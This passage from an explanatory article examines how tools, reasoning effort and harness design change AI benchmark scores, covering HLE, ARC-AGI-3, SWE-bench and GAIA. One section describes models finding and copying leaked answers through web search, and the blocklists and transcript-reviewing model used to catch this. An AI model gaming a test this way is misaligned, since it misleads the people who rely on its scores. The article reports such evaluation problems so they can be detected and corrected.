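The table also shows tools changing the order of models. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores more than four points higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This lead is unlikely to be chance, since with 2,500 questions each score has a standard error of about one point. With tools, Gemini scores lowest of the three, but the gap is so small that it is safer to call them level.

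### More than tools changes between the two runs

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview with and without tools differed in more than access to search and code. Without tools, the model could only reason. With tools, it could search the web, open pages, run code and call its tools from inside a program. The harness also compacted the model's context every 50,000 tokens, replacing earlier work with a summary, so that a run could continue for up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from working for longer. A cleaner comparison would use the same token limit and the same compaction in both runs.

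The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the tools. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on HLE at its lowest effort setting, 55.4% at its second highest, and slightly less at its highest. That 12.4-point range is larger than seven of the ten gains in the table.

Refusals affect scores too. Fable 5 has safety filters that stop it from answering many questions about biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that it refused 9% of HLE's questions. It scored 53% in that test, compared with 59.0% in Anthropic's own table. If a laboratory removed the filters only for the run with tools, or only for the run without them, it could easily create or hide a gain the size of Fable 5's.

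### Larger gains from running code

The biggest gains are on technical tests with images. gmagazine reports that Opus 5 scored 29.6% on one such test, Chartography, without tools and 83.0% with an image-cropping tool and a container (an isolated computer for running code). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real documents, without help, 72.7% in an internal harness and 87.6% with tools for running Python code.

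BenchCAD is an engineering test in which the model writes code for a three-dimensional object shown in a picture. The score is the volume that the model's object and the correct one share, divided by the volume that the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Tools raised Opus 5's score from 0.366 to 0.821, putting it well ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had scored slightly higher without tools and rose from 0.384 to 0.678. OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified BenchCAD in three ways, which makes it risky to compare these scores with those of other companies' models.

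These gains are much larger than those on HLE, seemingly because the tools remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already has, much as measuring where infants look did in the research that Firestone described. A cropping tool lets the model examine a small area closely but contains no knowledge of charts or machine parts. Code lets the model measure what it finds or compare its own drawing with the original. A score of 29.6% badly understated what Opus 5 could do with a chart once it could enlarge it.

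### Facts, calculations, checks and notes

A model's gain from using a tool can come from the model's own ability, the work the tool does, or the model's skill in using the tool. How much each contributes depends on the kind of help the tool provides.

*Looked-up facts* are mostly the tool's contribution, because the model's weights lack them. But HLE was designed to exclude questions that a quick search would answer, so the model usually has to decide what to look for, combine several pages and reject misleading ones. If a model misses a question with a search engine but solves it once the tester pastes in the relevant pages, it failed at searching.

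Code execution also handles *exact calculation*, but the model still has to write the right program, which is often the hard part of a word problem. Strong models now have less trouble with arithmetic than many people assume. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), models work out the taxes and benefits of 100 American households, and the best of them, GPT-6 Sol, gets 95.0% of the amounts exactly right, so a calculator could add little.

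*Checking* depends more on the model. A code interpreter can run a check, but the model has to think of one and act on the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes an engineer at a trading firm who had the model build a feed of market data. There was no live feed to compare it with, so Opus 5 wrote a program to test whether the code read the exchange's data correctly.

*Stored notes* contain only what the model has written or copied, so they add no new ability, but models differ widely in how much they gain from them. When Anthropic had models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Both had the same kind of memory, so the difference probably reflects skill in choosing what to write down and using it later. The result doesn't show that Fable 5 would remember anything without the files.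 On ARC-AGI-3, how the harness handles memory also matters a good deal.

Skill with tools is easiest to see when several models have the same ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing, but the harness gave them no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 repeatedly solved the task by writing its own image-analysis program, extracting the shapes from the raw pixels and rebuilding the part. No competing model solved it in five attempts with the same setup. Anthropic picked this single example to advertise its model, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen. But it does show that a score with tools can reflect a great deal of the model's own ability.

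### How search can leak the answers

HLE is public, so a model that searches for the wording of a question may find the dataset, or a paper or blog post that quotes the question with its answer. The model then gets credit for copying the answer. This leakage inflates only the score with tools, which makes the gain from tools look larger than it is.

The usual defence against models looking up the answers is a blocklist, a list of websites that their tools may not open. For its model Muse Spark 1.1, Meta blocked four domains, according to LLM Reference: huggingface.co, kaggle.com, paperswithcode.com and lmsys.org. These are obvious places to look for a benchmark, but the model could still open a copy on any other site. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss HLE in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. The search tool needs the blocklist too because search results often show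 an extract from each page, which may include the answer.

If the code execution container has internet access, the model might download a copy of the dataset without using the search tool, unless the tester blocks the same sites for the whole container. New pages with leaked answers stay accessible until somebody notices them and adds them to the blocklist. Blocking an entire domain also removes legitimate material.

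As a second defence for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model, Opus 4.6, read every transcript and flag any in which the answer seemed to come from a source about HLE. Anthropic then marked confirmed cases as wrong. This review can catch pages that the blocklist missed, but it may overlook an answer on a page that doesn't mention HLE. Marking confirmed cases wrong is also strict, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

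Neither defence helps if a model has already seen the answers in training. Its score without tools then rises as well, so the gain from tools may look smaller than it is. Keeping the test questions private would avoid most of these problems.

Readers can rarely tell how much leakage affected a particular score. LLM Reference lists 16 results on HLE with tools, but it records no harness for 11 of them and gives a blocklist only for Muse Spark 1.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 17.3-point gain, the largest in the table above, comes from a test whose tools DeepSeek did not describe. The model may be excellent at searching, but the published information can't rule out that a weaker blocklist contributed to the gain.

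### The tool-use tax

Tools can also make a model worse. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the term "tool-use tax" for the loss caused by the procedure of calling tools. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One set of questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and the models had a calculator. They also made versions of each problem with distracting text, such as irrelevant background or facts about a similar person.

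To find where the losses arose, they moved from no tools to full tools in stages:

1. The model reasons step by step in the ordinary way.
2. It receives a prompt in the format used for tool calls, but has no tools.
3. It can make tool calls, but they return a dummy result.
4. The calculator works.

Subtracting the accuracy at each stage from the accuracy at the next gives the effect of the prompt format, the calling protocol and the working tool. The three effects add up exactly to the total change:

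accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools = format effect + protocol effect + execution effect

| GSM8K with distractors | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls with dummy results | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| *Format effect (points)* | −0.6 | −12.8 | −4.0 |
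| *Protocol effect* | −54.2 | −27.6 | −37.9 |
| *Execution effect* | +21.4 | +24.8 | +27.8 |
| **Total change** | **−33.4** | **−15.6** | **−14.1** |

All three models did worse with a calculator. The protocol effect may be overstated, because a dummy result may confuse a model that expects a number. Part of Qwen3-4B's 54-point loss could therefore come from the useless output rather than from the act of calling a tool. A working calculator removes that confusion, so the execution effect would be overstated by the same amount. The total effect is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the dummy stage.

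Using the calculator seems to lower accuracy even without distracting text, although Zhang and colleagues present their result as a finding about distractors. On the original problems, which had no distractors, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% alone and 75.4% with the calculator, a loss of 17.8 points. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original problems than on average. Distractors mainly lowered scores when the models reasoned without the calculator.

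The calculator helped with some problems, but the models could usually solve those problems without it. Qwen3-4B succeeded with the working tool and failed with the dummy one in 673 cases, and it also solved 603 of these (90%) by ordinary reasoning. For the other two models, the overlap was 94% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues call this the capability overlap principle: when a tool mostly repeats what the model can already do, its benefit may be too small to outweigh the errors introduced by using it.

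Many of those errors were basic, and the most common was stopping before doing enough calculation. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer, yet GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, less than it did with no tool. A small program that could make the model take another step before answering raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1% on a held-out set of problems. Adding an instruction to reflect after each calculation raised it to 74.9%, still about eight points below its score with ordinary reasoning. The same changes helped the larger Qwen model much less.

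On HotpotQA, where the models had to combine facts from several passages, tools lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The two stronger models needed the tools more on this benchmark, since only 67% and 56% of the cases that the tools rescued were ones the model had solved without them.

These are small or older models working on problems that they mostly solve without help, so the 14-to-33-point losses shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. All ten models in the HLE table gained from tools overall, but an overall gain can hide losses from clumsy tool use. If Opus 5 lost 3 points of HLE that way and gained 11.4 from search and code, its published scores would be the same as if it had gained 8.4 and lost nothing. To distinguish these cases, laboratories would have to publish results question by question, and ideally repeat the intermediate stages.

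Tools can also make agents slower and increase their token use without improving accuracy. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, found that tools generally increased token use, most of all for an agent with a very large library of tools. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems, found that tools slowed one design by a median of 34.1 seconds, though a web search sometimes saved more work than it caused. Giving an agent fewer tools doesn't always save money. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) limited coding agents to a single tool for running code. On repairs to existing software, this cut the cost of OpenAI's Codex by 19.9%, while the cost of Claude rose by 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

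### A tool call that switched off reasoning

PolicyBench shows how a tool can lower a score for a reason unrelated to the tool's usefulness. PolicyEngine's harness forced many of the models to call a tool that only submitted their answers. For three Claude models, forcing this call also switched off extended thinking, the written reasoning that normally comes before an answer.

When forced to call the tool, Claude Opus 5 got 84.0% of the amounts exactly right and ranked 20th of 46 models. PolicyEngine then reran it with the same tool but let the model decide when to call it, and the score rose to 90.0%, enough for 10th place. That six-point gain is nearly as large as the one Opus 5 got on HLE from search, code and everything else that came with them.

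PolicyEngine did a similar rerun of Claude Fable 5.1, which reasoned in both runs. It had originally taken that model's answers as structured text because the model rejects forced tool calls. The score went from 90.8% to 91.7%, a change small enough to be chance. How a model submits its answer therefore seems to matter little by itself, and most of Opus 5's loss probably came from the missing reasoning. PolicyEngine has kept the 84.0% on its leaderboard, with the second result marked beside it, and plans to let every model choose when to call the tool in the next version.

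## How did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with a provider harness. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model still had when it chose its next move. Neither let the model search the web or run code.

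### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to try things and watch what changes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made the games unlike existing video games. They wanted players to rely on reasoning and a few basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and fall. This design fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning.

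ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the developers' servers receive them during the test. It keeps the last 55 for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. That is why ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

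The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Let *h* be roughly the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and *a* the number that the AI took. The AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

or zero if it doesn't finish. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the run at about five times the human number, where the level would be worth only 4%. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.

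Under these scoring rules, an AI that matched people on the first three levels of a six-level game and then got stuck would score 29%. One that finished the whole game but took twice as many actions as people would score lower, at 25%. So a low score doesn't always mean that the AI failed to work out the game's rules.

In March 2026, though, the models really were failing. The best at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The next models did not beat that top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

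### What the software keeps between moves

OpenAI described how the standard harness worked in July 2026. Each turn goes roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model a general instruction to win the game, the record of earlier turns, and the current grid written out as text.
2. The model reasons privately, then outputs a reply with its next action and any notes for later turns.
3. The software makes the move and adds the reply and the new grid to the record. It discards the private reasoning.
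4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the software deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most 42 grids. Level 6 of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions, so the start of a level can disappear from the record before the model reaches the end. Old notes disappear too, unless the model has copied them into a newer reply. A furniture clerk working this way would forget each customer's order after hanging up, except for what was on the notepad, and would keep losing the notepad's oldest pages.

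ARC Prize's provider harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter, changes the last two steps. The private reasoning stays in the history, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history grows too long, the provider's software compacts it instead of deleting the oldest part. Anthropic's harness also compacted the history on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The provider harness contains no advice about the games.

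Some of the failures in the standard harness look like failures of memory. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.8 finished three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five contradictory theories of how the game worked. A model without its earlier reasoning could easily return to an idea it had already rejected. But people with good memories also return to rejected ideas, so one such game is weak evidence that memory was the cause.

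### Scores and costs at each level of effort

ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. All results are for the semi-private games, and costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness | Cost with standard | Cost with provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
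| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and 80 at low effort.

Under the standard harness, reasoning effort matters a great deal, probably because the model has to work out the game again on every turn from the grids and its notes, and more reasoning helps it do that. When its earlier reasoning is kept, the model can continue from where it was, and even a low effort setting is enough.

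The bottom row complicates this explanation. If "none" really means no private reasoning, the provider harness had no reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 61 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction. Oddly, Astra also scored twice as high under the standard harness with reasoning set to "none" as with it set to "low". At "none", the model may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, whereas at "low" it reasoned privately and lost that work. Runs with only preserved reasoning or only compaction switched on would help to settle both questions.

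The provider scores are too close together for their order to mean much. ARC Prize scores a single run, according to its *Official Testing Policy*, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. The 99.9% is the best of six tries at slightly different settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. In the published announcement, OpenAI used 99.9% and declared the benchmark saturated.

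Effort may still matter despite the flat column, because a model that solves nearly every game as efficiently as people do has almost no room left to improve its score. Cost still fell as effort rose, perhaps because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves. On a harder set of games, scores might well differ between effort settings again.

The standard harness therefore seems to test both whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game and whether it can write notes good enough to continue from. Astra invented a shorthand for each game that recorded the positions of objects, the rules found so far and the moves still to make. ARC Prize found its notes more precise and denser than those of other models, but they evidently still left out a lot that Astra needed. The provider harness removes most of the need for note-taking, and Astra's results there show that the model itself could learn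 almost all of the games.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

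OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July 2026, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Two of its staff, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, looked through the logs and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

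They reran the test with retained reasoning and compaction. The score tripled and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. But the figures in the resulting argument come from different sets of games:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
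| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |

The tripling is from 13.3% to 38.3%, both measured on the public games. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% makes the gain look fivefold, partly because the two scores come from different games. The claim in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, also compares scores from different games, and those scores come from different harnesses as well.

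ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones. The current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, with models expected to do worse on them. Sol and Opus 4.8 both did better on the public games, where Opus 4.8 scored 4.9%, compared with 1.5% on the semi-private ones. These results support the paper, but two models are too few to convert Sol's 38.3% into a semi-private score.

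OpenAI mainly argued that it trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning, and that its products work the same way. The standard harness therefore tested Sol under conditions it would rarely meet in use. The Decoder also reports a question about whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the two models were tested under different conditions, even though the harness was nominally the same.

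Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but did not object to general settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make the comparison unequal, but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The same confusion returned with Astra, when many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. Under the standard harness, the improvement was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%. But Astra did no better than the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where both got 61.

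### Why ARC Prize keeps a standard harness

ARC Prize wants to give people and machines the same test. Its human testers arrived with no briefing, no practice and no tools, so ARC Prize tries not to give an AI information or strategies the testers lacked. It also leaves web search off because searches could leak the semi-private games onto the web.

This principle is hard to apply to memory. A human tester keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, but the standard harness discards the model's reasoning between moves. The model does get an exact written copy of recent grids, which people had to remember. Neither harness really reproduces the human conditions, but the provider harness is arguably closer on what matters most here, keeping a train of thought.

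ARC Prize's other, stronger reason is that it wants to measure the intelligence of the AI system, not of whoever built the harness. To show how much a harness can do, it released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. It also objects to subtler help, such as tools chosen with these games in mind.

At launch, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would use no harness beyond a minimal interface. Since Astra, it has reported standard and provider results separately, with labels. This seems sensible, because the worry about human knowledge doesn't apply to a setting that only stops deleting the model's reasoning. ARC Prize had also predicted that good general ideas would move from external harnesses into developers' own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way to prompt GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

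### The Duke harness

A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. The team developed it on three public games and solved all three in about as many actions as people take. ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set, which the team had not seen.

The harness's effect varied greatly between games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

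A large gain on one game is a poor predictor of the gain on the next, even when the harness's builders had seen neither. TR87 and BP35 were both outside the three development games, yet the harness carried over almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other. If the same people had tuned a harness on all 25 public games, that difference could have been completely hidden. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but these two examples don't quite show that, because both games were unseen.

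ARC Prize also concluded from TR87 that reading the grids is not what holds models back. *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of discovery in games, gives some reason to doubt this. It rewrote five public games with short strings of text in place of the grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private set, cleared every level of all five. Seeing and spatial reasoning may therefore account for much of the difficulty. However, the rewritten puzzles were not exact copies. Short strings also take up much less room than a grid of 4,096 cells, so the model may have done better partly because it could keep more of its history.

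### When the model can write code

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with an isolated sandbox for running programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

ARC Prize treats this as the "combined performance of the model and its tools", because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The distinction matters because only moves in the real game count as actions, so an agent can build its own copy of the game, try thousands of moves there, and play only the best sequence. People can think ahead too, but nobody can search thousands of positions in their head. A high efficiency score may therefore partly reflect how fast the computer searches.

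Still, Astra itself worked out what to search and wrote those programs for the sandbox to run, which is quite different from using a harness with a built-in maze solver. Deciding that a patrol can be predicted, and writing a program that predicts it, is a large part of understanding the game.

Code can raise a weaker model's score by even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. On the same public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.4% with this method. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at higher effort and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the gain. Their harness also includes instructions for approaching an unknown game, which is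 the kind of human help that ARC Prize wants to exclude.

That objection is weaker against a harness made for general use. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the same minimal harness that developers use for ordinary products. NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 scored 100% in NVIDIA's own agent system, and compares this with a 30% baseline, which is ARC Prize's semi-private result. Outside groups can't run the semi-private games, so the 70-point gain probably comes from comparing scores on two different sets of games, as OpenAI's critics and supporters did.

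A harness of this kind doesn't need a leading commercial model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Anyone can read these files, unlike the hidden reasoning in the provider harness. Frieder also trained one of the selected entries further on records of agents at work, so the results can't be credited entirely to the software around the model.

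### Which model leads now?

By December 2026 several models had nearly perfect scores with a provider harness, but none came close with the standard one. The standard scores for the newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the harness. That score presumably belongs in the provider column, because it is so far above the model's standard score.

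| Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the standard harness but comes third under the provider harness. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable under the standard harness and level with it under the provider harness. Someone who compared GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% from separate announcements could wrongly conclude that Astra is far ahead.

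Fable's smaller gain may mean that it writes better notes or that the standard harness happens to suit Claude models. These scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a company that keeps the provider's memory features on has little reason to choose among these four models by their ARC-AGI-3 scores, because all four then score within 2.5 points of each other.

Cheaper models still get very different scores on the benchmark. ARC Prize reports 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 35.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10.1% for Grok 4.7 and 5.8% for a recent version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Before using these scores to choose a model, a buyer would need to find out which harness produced each one, since switching harness changed Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points.

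## How much of an agent's score comes from the software around the model?

Changing the harness moved some ARC-AGI-3 scores by tens of points, but few jobs resemble an unfamiliar puzzle game. Researchers have also tested the same model with different harnesses on software repairs, web research and medical records. Some found that the harness mattered several times as much as the model, and others found hardly any effect. Much of this disagreement comes from which models and harnesses they chose.

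### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, when models are about equally strong, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. (This is a different group from the one that measured the tool-use tax.) Their main experiment uses 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software.

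The study tested three harnesses. The minimal one sends the model the full history of its work and the raw text of any error, and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarises older steps, brings back the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls up to three times. The full one also has the model check its work at every step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier saved state. Three models each attempted every task twice in each harness.

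| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 13.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 12.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 29.56 |
| **Variance between models** | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | |

The variance of a set of scores is the average of their squared distances from the mean. GLM-5.1's scores have a mean of 58.2% and lie 5.7 points below it, 1.7 points below it and 7.3 points above it, so their variance is 29.56. The same calculation down a column shows how much the models differ within one harness. The variances in the last column average 18.48 and those in the bottom row average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

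Both averages also include the interaction, which measures how far particular pairings depart from what the model's and the harness's own averages would predict. For example, those averages predict 63.2% for GLM-5.1 in the full harness, but it scored 65.5%. Wang and colleagues prove, in their study of medical agents, that the two averages split as follows:

variance between harnesses = harness effect + interaction = 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48

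variance between models = model effect + interaction = 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37

The harness effect alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the grid, and the model effect accounts for 3%. The variance ratio of 7.8 looks larger than the underlying differences because variance squares them. In points, the typical spread is 4.3 between harnesses and 1.5 between models, a little under three to one.

### What the ratio depends on

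Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored 44.6, 45.3 and 45.4 on a public coding leaderboard, because their claim only concerns models of similar strength. This choice nearly guaranteed a small difference between the models, so almost any change of harness would look large in comparison.

The minimal harness, a deliberately bare baseline, widened the other spread. Without it, the same formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

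*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used the same benchmark but models of very different strength. It tested them in harnesses that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its history. The scores below cover 445 of the easier tasks (391 for Claude Opus 5.5) and average repeated runs where there were any.

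| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

For this grid, the formula gives a variance of 5.4 between harnesses and 87.5 between models, a ratio of 0.06 instead of 7.8. Both ratios are correct for the models and harnesses used to calculate them, but neither measures how much harnesses matter in general.

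Wang and colleagues' results show that the ratio depends on which tasks and models are tested. They ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and the ratio ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the kind of task. When they kept only three of the models, the ratio for finding facts in long patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45, which made the harness look more important than the model.

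Even Zhang's full harness may have been weak. In mini-SWE-agent, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 67% of tasks when run on nearly the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4, one of the leading models of early 2026, solved 63.5% of a similar mix of tasks in Zhang's full harness. The limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply may partly explain the lower score. If so, some of the gains in the grid come from fixing problems that a good ordinary harness wouldn't have.

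### Six reversals and the role of chance

Zhang and colleagues also counted reversals, in which two models swap places when the harness changes. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the order flipped in six. Six is the maximum, because any two models can swap places in at most two of the three harness comparisons, but chance could easily produce that many. If the three models were equally good and their order in each harness were random, all six reversals would occur about 47% of the time.

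The gaps behind the reversals are also small. Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts. With 100 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, and no two models in the same harness differ by more than that. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all three attempted the same tasks. But even if two models had different results on only ten tasks, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps in the grid.

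The evidence for the harness effect is stronger. All three models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. The logs contain a possible explanation. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless tests before the agent submitted its work.

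Chance affects harness comparisons too, and most studies run each pairing of model and harness only once. Liu and Han therefore reran agents with nothing changed and counted how many tasks flipped between success and failure. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median rerun changed 13% of results, and so did the median switch to another harness. With so few tasks, a study would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

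It is therefore puzzling that the two runs of each pairing in Zhang's data never differ by more than one point. Liu and Han cite an experiment on the same benchmark in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6 points, and scores on a set of 100 tasks should vary more than scores on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why their agents' scores were so stable.

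Two of the differences Liu and Han found do look like real harness effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently because it doesn't continue replies that reach the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. A programmer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well it works with the other.

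### A preregistered test with web research

Coding agents mostly work with files and commands. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He preregistered the study, which means that he published his predictions and methods before collecting the data. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each in three harnesses:

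- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- Planner-actor-rater has the same model make a plan, carry it out, and then judge whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-executor has the model write one plan without tools and then follow it.

The results for the harder questions leave out attempts that a software fault stopped.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap with equal tools (points) |
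|---|---|---|---|---|---|
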